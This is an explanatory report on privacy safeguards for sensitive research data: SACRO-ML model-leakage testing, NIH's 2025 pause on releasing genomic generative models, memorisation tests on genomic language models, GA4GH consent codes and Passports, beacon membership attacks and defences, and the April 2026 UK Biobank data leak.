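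The attacks became part of SACRO-ML, a free software package that works before and after training. Before training, it warns researchers about settings that tend to produce models that leak data. It covers decision trees, random forests (large collections of decision trees), support vector machines and neural networks built with the Keras library. Each TRE records its limits, such as the smallest permitted leaf, in a file that researchers cannot change. Smith and colleagues reason that researchers and checkers should know that some settings are dangerous, but can't be expected to remember which ones. An early warning also spares researchers from training a model that the TRE would refuse to release.

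Where it can, the package adds the noise of differential privacy during training. This guarantees that, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S).

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. An attacker who starts with even odds that a person was in the data can never become more than e^ε/(1 + e^ε) certain of it. That limit is about 52% when ε is 0.1, 73% when it is 1 and over 99% when it is 5, so a promise of differential privacy means little without the value of ε. A smaller ε requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate.

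After training, SACRO-ML runs attacks on the finished model and writes a report for the checker. The attacks include the likelihood ratio attack and a version of membership inference that trains the attacking program on the actual lists of records that were and were not used in training. A real attacker would not have these lists, but the TRE needs a worst-case estimate because it cannot recall a released model when someone invents a better attack. The estimate is still incomplete because the attacking program uses only the model's outputs, while anyone who receives the model also gets its parameters.

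The attacks can also run on saved predictions from models written in other programming languages. Smith and colleagues describe how the tools work but give no results from confidential datasets. Their paper shows that a TRE can run the tests, but not how often a model that passed would later leak data.

*Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, a study of the operational risks, found many unresolved issues and described checking models as still very much a specialist activity. In September and October 2025, members of the same research community presented posters on a successor framework called RELEASE-AI, including a practical guide for TREs, according to the University of Dundee's *GRAIMATTER guidelines and resources for AI model access*. By 2026, then, a British TRE had free software for testing common types of model but still needed a specialist to interpret the results.

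### Fixed rules or trained judgement

Tools for checking ordinary statistics are more developed than those for trained models. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes the related SACRO toolkit, which checks tables, graphs and regressions as the researcher produces them. The researcher puts "acro" before the usual command, and the software marks the result as a pass, a fail or a case for review. A pass means only that the result meets the minimum standards staff would otherwise check by hand, and a person still decides whether to release it.

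OpenSAFELY, a health data platform at Oxford, and four Scottish trusted research environments (TREs) took part in the project. Organisations now introducing the toolkit include Public Health Scotland and the SAIL Databank in Wales. The toolkit does not yet compare one table with another, so it would miss the problem of the single older harpsichord maker.

Preen and colleagues designed the toolkit to support judgement because they consider it extremely difficult to write fixed rules that are neither too strict nor too loose. For example, a zero in a table of incomes may show that nobody in a village earned more than a certain amount, which reveals something about every resident. But a zero showing that nobody born without a certain organ developed cancer of that organ reveals nothing. A rule that treated all zeros alike would either block the harmless table or release the revealing one.

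Under the alternative, principles-based checking, the usual limits are a starting point. A researcher who wants an exception must show that the result reveals nothing sensitive, that it matters and that the case is unusual. The checker then decides. Both need training for this, and trusted research environments already lack staff for output checking.

Fixed rules are cheaper and apply equally to everyone. DataSHIELD, a system for analysing sensitive data remotely, relies on them entirely. Researchers never see the records and can use only a restricted set of commands, so nobody has to check the results by hand. But some of its rules differ from standard British practice. For example, it permits minimum and maximum values, either of which may belong to one identifiable person.

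Checking trained models takes more judgement than checking tables, and the judgement is harder. A checker can see that a cell in a table is too small, but has to judge a model from test scores. The acceptable score depends on the data. An attack that succeeds slightly more often than chance matters more for a model trained on HIV clinic records than for one trained on a commuting survey. SACRO-ML offers a reasonable compromise, with fixed limits on settings known to be risky and human judgement on the attack results. Each TRE still has to decide how much risk to accept.

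### The NIH pause on generative models

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research and controls access to large collections of human genomic data, set a fixed rule for generative AI models trained on that data. Its notice of 28 March 2025, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, classes these models, including their parameters, as data derivatives. Researchers can use the data only for approved projects and must sign an agreement that covers the data and anything derived from it.

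The agreement already barred researchers from passing derivatives to outsiders or keeping them after a project closed. NIH's decision applied both restrictions to generative models. Researchers may still train such models if NIH approves the use, and may share them with collaborators who are also approved users. They can also ask to renew an expiring project so that they can keep using the model. But they cannot publish the model, regardless of any test results.

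NIH gave its reasons on 30 May 2025 in *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*. It feared that generative models might memorise and leak their training data, and described the pause as temporary. Leaks of genomic data are unusually serious because nobody can replace a leaked genome, a few hundred genetic variants are enough to identify most people, and a leak also exposes relatives who never agreed to take part. Nemecek and colleagues recount that a similar risk had surprised NIH before. It restricted public access to summary statistics after researchers showed that these could reveal whether one person's DNA was in a mixed sample, even if it made up only 0.1% of the total.

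### Tests of genomic models

A year after the notice, Nemecek and colleagues measured how much genomic language models memorise. These models learn patterns in DNA the way a chatbot's model learns patterns in text. The team trained each of four models on 1,000 short DNA sequences and 100 random 64-letter sequences that served as markers. They inserted some markers once and others 5, 10 or 20 times. Because the markers were random, a model could reliably complete one only if it had memorised it.

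The team gave each model the beginning of a marker and tried to recover the rest. They also compared each model's perplexity (how badly it predicts a sequence) on the markers and on sequences outside the training data. A ratio above 1 in the last column below suggests memorisation. The ranges cover four datasets: random sequences, *E. coli*, yeast and a collection of gene-control regions.

| Model | Parameters | Markers recovered | Perplexity on outside sequences ÷ perplexity on markers |
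|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleDNALM | 12.9 million | 45–51% | 1.00–1.02 |
| HyenaDNA | 14.2 million | 15–23% | 0.53–0.96 |
| DNABERT-2 | 117 million | 9–17% | 1.51–1.61 |
| Evo | 7 billion | 67–100% | 1.29–1.53 |

A checker who measured only perplexity would have passed SimpleDNALM, although the team recovered about half of its markers. DNABERT-2's perplexity showed clear signs of memorisation, but the team could recover few of its markers. Membership inference worked moderately well on all four models, with AUCs from 0.70 to 0.79. Nemecek and colleagues therefore recommend scoring each model by its worst result. On the gene-control data, Evo scored 0.34 for perplexity, 0.40 for membership inference and 1.00 for recovery, on scales where 1 is the highest risk. The average, 0.58, would not show that the team recovered every marker.

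From SimpleDNALM, the team recovered 8–12% of the markers it had inserted once and 88–100% of those it had inserted 20 times. Removing duplicates from the training data should therefore help with a model like this one. It would not have protected Evo, from which the team recovered every marker in the three datasets of real DNA, including those inserted only once. Evo was by far the largest model and the only one that the team trained with a method that adjusts relatively few parameters. The experiment can't separate the effects of size and method, but it does show that using this method is not a sufficient safeguard.

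These results support NIH's concern but don't show how much human data a real model would leak. None of the datasets came from a group of human patients or volunteers, and the team chose small training sets because earlier research had found them the most vulnerable. The same research found that membership inference did barely better than guessing on large language models with very large training sets. NIH's rule applies regardless of training set size, so it covers a model trained on hundreds of thousands of genomes as well as one adjusted on a few hundred. The notice does not mention decision trees in which a leaf holds only one patient.

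### Consultation and the position in late 2026

In a consultation that closed on 16 July 2025, NIH asked how serious the risk of leakage was, which privacy technologies might reduce it, and what else might help. Differential privacy is an obvious candidate, but its guarantee depends on each person's record being independent of the others. Relatives' records are not independent because relatives share DNA, and Nemecek and colleagues cite research showing that this weakens the protection.

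*Regulating genome language models* (Sokhansanj and Rosen, 2025) describes the conflict behind the pause. AI researchers value open release because it lets others build on their work, while the rules for genomic data depend on controlling who has access. Sokhansanj and Rosen accept that a model's complexity makes it hard to audit what genetic information its parameters contain. Filtering the model's replies would not solve this, because anyone with the parameters could examine them without supervision. They propose certifying models for release against a clear standard.

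Without such a standard, a custodian that can't inspect an output has to either rely on tests that may miss something or keep the output inside the secure environment. NIH kept it inside, which is defensible for data that nobody can change after a leak. But this makes published findings harder to verify. Only approved users can check them against the model, and nobody can once the team deletes it at the end of the project.

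The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), which represents more than 6,000 specialists in health data, raised related objections in March 2026 to a later NIH proposal on controlled data in general. In its *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026), AMIA urged NIH to base its controls on the risk in each case, not on the type of data alone, and to explicitly allow reproducible AI development. It also asked whether working in an enclave would satisfy the rules.

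NIH has since published the comments from the 2025 consultation, but it appears not to have issued the promised guidance by early December 2026, which leaves the pause in force. Its December 2025 draft policy (NIH, 2025) does not mention generative models, but it discusses a comparable service, the imputation server, which fills gaps in a user's genetic data by comparing them with a reference panel built from many other people's genomes. Users of the server that NIH already allows never hold the reference panel. They upload their data and receive encrypted results, and the server deletes the data after seven days.

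NIH asked whether approved researchers should be able to run such servers themselves, provided that they protect against known attacks and meet its security standards, and that a federal agency funds or operates the server. Outsiders could query a generative model in the same way, without ever receiving its parameters. This would not prevent membership inference, which can work from a model's outputs alone. But the custodian could limit the number of queries, watch for suspicious ones and shut the service down if someone found a better attack.

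## Genomic data access under GA4GH standards

Besides NIH, hospitals, universities, national programmes and large collections such as UK Biobank each hold DNA data from the people they recruited, and some laws require the data to stay in one country. These custodians also made different promises to donors. One study's donors may have agreed to any research, and another's only to research on diabetes. *Consent Codes* also gives the example of studies in which only some participants limited their data to not-for-profit use.

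Researchers need to combine these collections because many variants (differences in DNA) that matter in disease are rare. If one person in 10,000 carries a variant, an archive of 5,000 people will probably contain no carriers.

The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH) writes free technical standards for sharing genomic data. More than 500 organisations have joined it, according to GA4GH. It doesn't hold the genomes or decide who gets access to them. Its standards support federated access, in which data stay with their custodians and researchers send analyses or queries to the data. Custodians use the Data Use Ontology to record which uses donors allowed. A Passport carries proof of a researcher's identity and of the access a custodian has granted. The Beacon standard lets researchers check whether an archive contains a genetic variant before they apply for access.

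### A request to a data access committee

Suppose a geneticist in Portugal is looking for inherited variants that raise the risk of melanoma. She wants a dataset of melanoma patients from a European archive and two datasets from an American one. The first American dataset covers people with various cancers. The second comes from a diabetes study, whose participants she wants to use as a comparison group.

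Each dataset has a data access committee, a panel that decides whether a proposed use fits what the donors consented to. For the American datasets, the researcher applies through dbGaP, NIH's database of genomes and health information. According to dbGaP, she creates a project, selects her datasets, fills in the forms and sends the request to her university's signing official. If the official approves the request, it goes to the committee.

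A data access committee checks that participants' consent permits the researcher's proposed use, that she is qualified and that she has the necessary ethics approvals, according to *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022). NIH also makes her university a party to the data use agreement, which NIH based its pause on sharing generative models on. The approved users include the researcher, the university's IT director, and the trainees, employees and contractors she supervises on the project.

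Access request forms take little time to complete. NIH (2026) estimates 45 minutes per request for the investigator and 30 for the signing official, and expects about 1,100 investigators to make four requests each per year. Most of the delay comes from committee review. GA4GH said when it approved the Data Use Ontology in 2019 that committees typically took two to six weeks, because someone had to compare each request with the particular wording of the dataset's consent.

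Applying for genomic data and receiving it could take months. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014) asked 80 dbGaP users how long this had taken for their first application. Thirty said less than three months, and another 30 said three to four months. Committees also varied in speed. One complaint in NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management* was that several committees answered within three business days, while the National Cancer Institute's took two months. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reported a median decision time of 28 days and a mean of 40 on a British platform for dementia research, so a minority of applicants waited far longer than the rest.

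Committees can also interpret the same words differently. According to *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021), some take a ban on "commercial use" to exclude all companies, while others take it to exclude commercial purposes, whoever the applicant is. If a drug company were funding the geneticist's work, one committee might therefore approve her request and another refuse it. A committee's interpretation can shift over the years, until it permits something the donors never agreed to.

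### Coding what donors allowed

The Data Use Ontology replaces each study's wording with shared terms that software can read. It has five terms for permissions and 13 for further conditions, such as "not-for-profit use only" (Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues, 2023, *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*).

The main permissions form a hierarchy. General research use includes health, medical or biomedical research, which includes research on a specific disease. A separate vocabulary names the disease and records, for example, that melanoma is a kind of cancer. A proposed use fits a dataset if it is the permitted use or a narrower kind of it, and if it meets all the further conditions.

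The geneticist codes her purpose as not-for-profit research on melanoma. Software can then compare it with each dataset's code.

| Dataset | What donors allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| European archive: melanoma patients | Health, medical or biomedical research | Fits, because melanoma research is health research |
| American archive: cancer patients | Research on cancer, not-for-profit only | Fits, because melanoma is a cancer and her work is not for profit |
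| American archive: diabetes study | Research on diabetes | Does not fit |

The researcher can't use the diabetes genomes, even as a comparison group, because the donors agreed only to diabetes research and the committee can't widen their consent. She needs a comparison group whose donors allowed general or health research, and she can search for one by data use code before applying.

At first, few researchers used the European archive's search tool. Lawson and colleagues report that between April and October 2020, only 2.6% of applicants for cancer datasets from the Sanger Institute, a British genome centre, had used it.

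### How well the codes and the matching work

By February 2021 custodians had attached these codes to more than 200,000 datasets. That total overstates how widely the codes were adopted, because a single Japanese biobank network accounted for 203,900 of the datasets by counting every sample as one. The other custodians in Lawson and colleagues' (2021) count had coded about 2,500 datasets between them.

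A better test is whether the terms can express the restrictions that studies have imposed. The 2023 study by Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues compared the terms with about 3,600 sets of restrictions in dbGaP and asked five experts, mostly chairs of NIH committees, about the unclear cases. The terms fully captured 93% of the restrictions and partly captured another 3%. Most of the restrictions they could not express named a field of research, such as ageing or smoking, or a loose group of disorders that the disease vocabulary doesn't treat as a unit. For "brain health and disease", the vocabulary had a code for brain disease but none for brain health.

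GA4GH had no plans to add terms for these cases, many of which came from old consent forms. It prefers a short list because a longer one would be harder to apply consistently. Some people with rare diseases worried that a short list could not represent their conditions. The ontology's developers replied that a broad permission already allows research on any rare disease. This should satisfy donors who want such research to happen, but not those who want their data used only for that research.

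*Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (Cabili, Lawson and colleagues, 2021) is the main comparison between software and a committee. The team tested the Data Use Oversight System, which matches research proposals to dataset restrictions, on selected datasets from the repository of the Broad Institute, the Massachusetts genomics centre that developed it. The team could code 118 of 123 dataset restrictions and all 52 research proposals, and the software's decisions were the same as the committee's every time. Rahimzadeh and colleagues put the number of requests compared at 51.

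The software matched the committee's decisions on all 51 requests, but a sample that small is statistically compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of up to about 6%. The comparison also involved only one institute's committee. Committees differ in how they read consent forms, so software that matches one may not match another. People had already translated the requests into codes before the test, and many of the difficult judgements arise during that translation.

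In a global survey of committee members, *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, 86% named better record keeping as a benefit of such software, 71% consistency and 63% speed. But the members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* unanimously rejected full automation. They doubted that software could assess ethical and cultural concerns about a study. Some committees include community members partly to assess these concerns, which the matching software doesn't attempt to do. It can classify a study of inherited intelligence as general research, but it can't detect that a small ethnic group whose genomes are in the dataset might find the study harmful.

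The Broad Institute uses the software to advise its committee, which still makes the decisions. The 2023 study describes a plan to automate decisions gradually, starting with datasets that allow general research. This order is sensible because those consents need the least interpretation. For older datasets, someone has to choose the codes years after the donors signed, and a wrong choice would affect every automatic decision based on it. GA4GH's guidance for new studies avoids this problem by putting the standard terms in the consent form.

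### Passports and visas

Once a committee approves a request, the computer that holds the data needs reliable proof of the approval. GA4GH's Passport supplies it as a set of digitally signed statements called visas. Voisin, Linden and colleagues (2021), in *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions*, describe five kinds, and each has a use in the geneticist's case:

- A role visa from her university confirms that she works there.
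- A researcher visa confirms that she meets an agreed definition of a genuine researcher.
- A terms visa records that she has accepted certain conditions.
- A linking visa shows that her university account and her archive account belong to the same person.
- An access visa records that a committee has granted her a particular dataset.

The American committee records its approval of the researcher's access to the cancer dataset in the archive's database. When she next logs in, one service turns that record into a signed visa. Another service, called a broker, checks her identity and gathers her visas into a Passport. The computing platform that holds the data then verifies the signatures and applies its own policy. The visa lists its issuer, the researcher, the dataset, the committee as the source of the approval, and the dates of approval and expiry. The sample visa published by Voisin and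 colleagues is valid for one year.

If anyone alters a visa, the signature no longer matches and the platform rejects the visa. The platform also denies access by default, so a researcher who was refused a diabetes dataset can't open it because she has no visa for it, and nobody has to record the refusal on the platform. A platform can require both the role visa and the access visa, in which case a researcher loses access to an approved dataset when she leaves her university, even if the committee's approval has months left.

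Datasets fall into three tiers. Anyone can use open data. Registered access requires researchers to identify themselves and accept conditions, and controlled access also requires a committee's approval. The first four visas can be enough for registered data, which often consist of summaries that help researchers decide which data to apply for.

A visa does not oblige another custodian to do anything. The European committee could take the American approval as a reason for a lighter review, or ignore it. Members of the Autism Sharing Initiative, a network of institutions that hold autism data, can accept researchers whom another member's committee has approved, or accept them only for less sensitive data. Voisin and colleagues acknowledge that the standard doesn't specify which issuers to trust, so custodians have to agree on that among themselves. A signature proves who issued a visa but doesn't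 show how carefully the issuer checked the researcher. A passport for AI researchers would have the same problem.

The fullest figures on the use of Passports are from 2021, when 32 services in ELIXIR, Europe's infrastructure for life-science data, accepted them and the European Genome-phenome Archive could deliver visas on behalf of 1,349 committees. By then NIH had built a broker called the Researcher Auth Service, and the charity Autism Speaks had used Passports for its collection of genomes since 2019. In a document with figures up to November 2025, NIH described the Researcher Auth Service as a single sign-on for participating repositories. So the standard is still in use at one of the largest custodians, but it is unclear how many others rely on it in 2026.

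GA4GH standards have not unified access even within NIH. FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, pointed out in March that NIH's repositories were spread over many institutes and used several access systems. It suggested merging some of them.

Recent papers suggest that researchers still wait weeks for access. *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* states that the NIH committee should answer within several weeks. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture* gives a range of three to nine weeks, including a study proposal and ethics approval. *Role of stem-like cells in chemotherapy resistance and relapse* gives a limit of 10 working days for replies to requests for data in the European archive. These figures are estimates rather than measurements, but they give no sign that machine-readable codes have removed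 the wait.

In 2021, GA4GH planned to go further by putting the data-use codes into visas, so that a committee could approve a researcher for a type of use instead of for each dataset. The geneticist could then open every new dataset that allowed not-for-profit cancer research without applying again. This could save far more time than faster review of single requests, but custodians would have to accept one another's judgement, which the technology can't ensure.

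### The Beacon service and the membership attack

A beacon is a web service that lets a geneticist check whether a dataset contains a variant before she applies for access, which can take two months. It answers only yes or no to questions such as "Does any genome here have an A at this position on chromosome 9?" A doctor treating a child with an unexplained disease could use a network of beacons to find out whether any archive holds a genome with the same variant.

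A single answer reveals almost nothing about any one person, but in 2015 Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante of Stanford University showed that many answers together could reveal whether a particular person's genome was in a beacon. An attacker who has a copy of that person's genome, perhaps from a genetic-testing file, asks the beacon about variants the person carries. Every answer should be yes if the person is in the beacon, apart from occasional errors in reading the DNA, and some should be no otherwise.

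The strength of the evidence depends on how rare the variants are. Let f be the share of all copies of the gene that have the variant, and N the number of people in the beacon. Each person has two copies, so if the target is absent,

P(yes) = 1 − (1 − f)^(2N).

In a beacon of 1,000 people, a yes for a variant with a frequency of 1 in 100 is virtually certain whether or not the target is there, so the attacker learns almost nothing. For a variant with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a yes without the target is only 18%, so a yes multiplies the odds that the target is in the beacon by about 5.5. Five such answers, for independently inherited variants, multiply the odds by about 5,000.

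Shringarpure and Bustamante's test did not use the frequency of each variant. In their simulations, the test needed about 5,000 questions to detect whether a person was in a beacon of 1,000 people, and it could also detect relatives. Later attacks that started with the rarest variants needed far fewer questions. If a beacon covers only people with one disease, learning that someone is in it reveals their diagnosis, as does learning that someone's records are in the training data of a model trained on HIV clinic records.

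Larger beacons make it harder to infer whether a particular person is in the data. With 10,000 people instead of 1,000, the chance that a beacon answers yes for the same rare variant when the target isn't in it rises from 18% to 86%, and each yes multiplies the odds that the target is in it by only about 1.2. But a study of a rare disease can't recruit 10,000 patients, and pooling its data with other collections hides which disease the carriers have, which may be what the researcher wants to know.

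Jean Louis Raisaro and colleagues tested other remedies in 2017. One is to add noise, so that the beacon sometimes answers no about a variant that only one person carries. A no then doesn't prove that the target is absent, and a run of yeses becomes less likely even when the target is present. But the noise also harms the people the service was meant to help, because a doctor looking for the only other known carrier of a variant may wrongly conclude that there isn't one.

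A query budget limits what each user can learn about each person in the beacon. Whenever a yes draws on someone's genome, the beacon deducts −ln P(yes) from that user's allowance for that person, which is a larger deduction for rarer variants. If the allowance is 3 and the beacon has 1,000 people, a user could receive 20 yeses about one person's variants with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, because each uses about 0.15 of the allowance. The user could receive only one yes about a variant with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, which uses 1.7. After that, the beacon answers that user as if the person were not in the dataset.

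This resembles the Census Bureau's running tally of released estimates, except that software keeps the count and includes every query a user makes. Ordinary searches stay accurate at first, but heavy users eventually receive false "no" answers. The method also fails if several users pool their answers or one attacker opens several accounts.

A budget requires the beacon to identify its users, so it works best in the registered tier. ELIXIR's network of beacons accepts Passports to identify them. Registration makes it easier to trace an attacker and harder to open extra accounts. It also adds a step to a service whose main attraction was speed, and can exclude people without a recognised institution, such as independent researchers and patients' families. Registration alone doesn't reduce what the answers reveal, so a custodian worried about dishonest researchers still needs a budget or noise.

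### US security rules and country restrictions since 2025

While GA4GH has tried to make access easier across borders, the United States has tightened its own rules, starting with computer security. From 25 January 2025, NIH applied stricter requirements to researchers who use its controlled genomic data and to developers who build tools for them, according to COGR (2024), an association of research universities. Institutions have to protect the data under a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171, which contains 110 security controls.

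In October 2025, Wake Forest University's research institute paused access to dbGaP and other controlled repositories while it added missing security controls, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025).

In April 2025 NIH also barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled data. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The geneticist in Portugal can still apply if her university meets the security standard, but a colleague in Shanghai with the same qualifications and project cannot. The rule addresses the risk that a government might compel an institution to hand over its data, which vetting individual researchers can't prevent, but it also excludes scientists who present no such risk.

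NIH (2025) then required the repositories to adopt standard access procedures from November 2025, and standard submission procedures and stronger security from 25 February 2026. A repository that can't comply may move its data to one that does. These standards could reduce some of the differences between committees that applicants had complained about.

The broadest change is still a draft. NIH (2025) proposed in December 2025 requiring controlled access for certain human data from all the research it supports. These data include genomes, health records, individual clinical trial results, and scans of the face or head. Researchers could share them openly only if the donors had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a federal law or international agreement required or allowed it.

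Under the draft, a repository that only asks users to register would not count as controlled access, so GA4GH's middle tier would not be enough for individual genomes. Beacons may not need controlled access, because NIH says it may issue guidance that summary results from many people don't normally require it. The draft would also stop NIH's institutes from adding to the genomic sharing policy, which should make its rules more uniform. Comments closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

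NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) contains 142 responses. Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that scientists in "lower-resourced settings" can't easily meet the security standard, so requiring it effectively prevents them from sharing data. Susan Tapert of the University of California, San Diego, who helps lead studies that thousands of investigators use each year, supported protecting participants but called the standard disproportionate. She argued that the government wrote it for information that could affect national security, but most NIH datasets no longer contain names or other direct identifiers.

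Tapert's argument is less persuasive for genomes than for the other data the draft would cover, because a genome can be identifiable even without a name. Uddin's point about cost applies to genomes too. Both work at large, well-funded universities, and if meeting the standard is a burden there, it is likely to be harder at a small college.

AMIA made a similar case for community organisations and new research programmes, and asked NIH to help them comply. It also doubted that strict rules for NIH-funded data alone would do much for national security when other holders of similar data don't have to follow them. Federated access could make compliance easier, because a college whose researchers analyse genomes on a custodian's platform has no copy to protect. The custodian would then have to pay for the computing or charge researchers for it.

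## The 2026 UK Biobank data leak

UK Biobank had already moved most of its researchers onto a platform of this kind by April 2026, when copies of its data appeared for sale on a Chinese shopping site. The charity holds genetic and health data on about 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. They agreed that approved university and company researchers from any country could use their data for health research in the public interest.

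In June 2026, UK Biobank (2026) published the findings of an Oversight Committee that its board had set up to investigate the leak. The committee was not fully independent. Three of its members were trustees, according to UK Biobank, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel, who had helped manage the response. But the committee could question staff directly, and it openly reported what the charity had failed to do.

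### From downloads to a platform

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012 and let them download the data to their own computers. It de-identified the data first by removing names, addresses, exact dates of birth and health service numbers. Each institution signed a Material Transfer Agreement, a contract of up to three years that required it to keep the data secure, share them with nobody else and delete them when the contract ended.

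UK Biobank accepted only institutions that had a record of legitimate health research and were not in a country under UK, US or EU sanctions. Its staff also checked each researcher's background and affiliation. The charity presented all this as an application of the Five Safes, but under "safe outputs" it listed only its review of researchers' publications. A reviewer who reads a finished paper can't tell what else the researcher took away. Culnane and colleagues had complained that the framework allows weak measures of this kind.

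Whole-genome files for 500,000 people run to petabytes, which made downloading them impractical. UK Biobank therefore opened a cloud platform to all its researchers in 2021, though they could still download most other data. In July 2024 it told them that new projects would have to use the platform, and in August it finished blocking downloads for existing projects. It made some exceptions, mainly after imaging researchers objected that the platform lacked the tools they needed.

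The platform marked UK Biobank's own files as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed to export their results. Someone could therefore copy a protected table into a new file, alter it slightly and download it as if it were a research result. The contract and the compulsory training forbade this, but the software did not prevent it.

UK Biobank publicly stressed that researchers were not allowed to download data from the platform. *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), by the privacy campaigners medConfidential, noted in March, a month before the leak, that the platform seemed to have no output checking. The committee confirmed that nobody reviewed exports before they left the platform. The company that ran the platform looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

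UK Biobank had known about this gap for at least a year. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government not to put family doctors' records on the platform until it could check outputs. The health records already there stayed under the weaker arrangement. UK Biobank spent most of 2025 specifying an automated checking system and invited bids in February 2026. Manual checks, like those at the US research data centers, looked too expensive because UK Biobank estimated it would need about 80 full-time staff to check the work of nearly 5,000 researchers a month.

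### Data posted with code

Researchers had already exposed some data by accident. Scientific journals encourage researchers to publish the code behind their results, usually on GitHub, a site for sharing software. A researcher who uploads a whole project folder may include a data file, or a notebook that has saved the tables it displayed. Deleting the file later doesn't fully remove the data, because GitHub keeps earlier versions. UK Biobank says it faced a growing number of these accidents during 2025.

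UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* describes how it looks for exposed data and tries to get them removed. Every day, its software searches GitHub and similar sites, quickly scanning every version of each file for patterns such as participants' code numbers. AI agents then read the suspicious projects to judge whether the data are real, and staff confirm the findings. If the researcher does not remove the data, UK Biobank can send the site a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. A notice can get a page removed quickly, but it does not affect copies that strangers have already made.

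Since 30 April 2026, researchers have also had to register their accounts on these sites and run a checking tool before posting code. UK Biobank suspended a major US university because a researcher there had been careless with the data.

The larger problem was the number of copies in circulation. By mid-2024 UK Biobank had supplied downloads to more than 4,000 projects. When the committee reported, about 700 institutions with expired contracts had not confirmed that they had deleted their data. About 1,200 projects were allowed to keep their copies until they ended, the last of them in April 2027.

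The Guardian reported on the GitHub exposures on 14 March 2026. Its article described a case in which a volunteer was re-identified with their cooperation. In response, Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants that after 14 years there was "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified".

His reply is consistent with the Guardian's example, but it is weak evidence of safety. Someone who secretly identified a volunteer would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. A relative, an employer or an insurer may also know some of the facts a cooperative volunteer could supply, such as the month of an operation. The committee expressed the record as a rate of less than one in 500,000, but that rate counts only known cases and does not estimate how often a determined attempt would succeed. It accepted that such an attempt was possible, though not easy, and that research on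 the risk lacked "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour".

### How the data reached the shopping site

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba Group. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 relevant listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered summary statistics that anyone can download for free, or help with analysis. Three appeared to offer data on individual volunteers.

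The listing in the email advertised records on all 500,000 volunteers, including diagnosis codes. UK Biobank posed as a possible buyer, and the seller sent screenshots. UK Biobank's analysts used these to trace the data to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, exported the data and advertised them.

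Analysts linked another listing to Tongji Hospital. The lead researcher there gave a similar explanation, saying that a temporary employee had gained access through a registered researcher's account.

The remaining listing showed participants' code numbers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But the Beijing team examined the seller's dataset and found that it did not match theirs. UK Biobank found that it had supplied that dataset to a different project, led by Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The committee could not explain how material from both projects came to be connected with one listing.

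The committee believes that in all three cases someone modified the data and exported them from the platform. It concedes that this account relies heavily on what the hospitals said and that UK Biobank had little chance to verify it. The Second Xiangya project had also downloaded data under the old rules, so the platform was not the only possible source. Logs going back to mid-2024 might settle the matter, but they may be incomplete.

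UK Biobank also believes that nobody bought data from these listings. But its own contractor obtained an extract of individual records connected with the Tongji listing, and the Beijing team had a dataset from another seller to examine. The sellers could evidently supply data, and taking down a listing does not delete the seller's copy.

Another anonymous report, on 25 April, concerned MUMDATA, a Chinese company that teaches medical data analysis. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the company's training materials to a project at Soochow University, but could not link the sample dataset it received to any particular project.

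### Detection and response times

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days after the email |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Staff open an incident within an hour of the email | 0 |
| 15 April | The general counsel tells the chief executive | 1 |
| 17 April | By this date UK Biobank has written to three institutions and Alibaba, and notified the UK data protection regulator | 3 |
| 20 April | UK Biobank asks the government for help with Alibaba | 6 |
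| 21 April | The listings it reported to the government appear to be gone; the full board learns of the leak | 7 |
| 23 April | UK Biobank closes the platform; a minister tells Parliament | 9 |
| 28 April | The first emails go to volunteers | 14 |
| 7 May | The last letters go out | 23 |

The committee did not say when the data was exported, so it may have been outside the platform for much longer than these three weeks. UK Biobank already paid a company to search the internet and the dark web for its data, but none of its monitoring detected the listings. The committee's risk adviser thought that UK Biobank might never have known about the listings without the anonymous email.

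The first technical response was fast, but the board and the volunteers learned of the leak late. UK Biobank had agreed with the government not to announce anything before Murray (2026) made the leak public in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, so many volunteers learned of it from the news. UK Biobank then spread about 313,000 emails over four days, partly to keep spam filters from blocking them, and posted letters to another 112,000 people.

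By 22 May, 158 volunteers, about one in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact, had confirmed that they wanted to withdraw. An earlier news story about researchers in China using the data had led to 166 withdrawals. With so few withdrawals, the leak seems to have done little immediate damage to the study, but volunteers can be unhappy without withdrawing, and the committee worried about trust in other health studies too.

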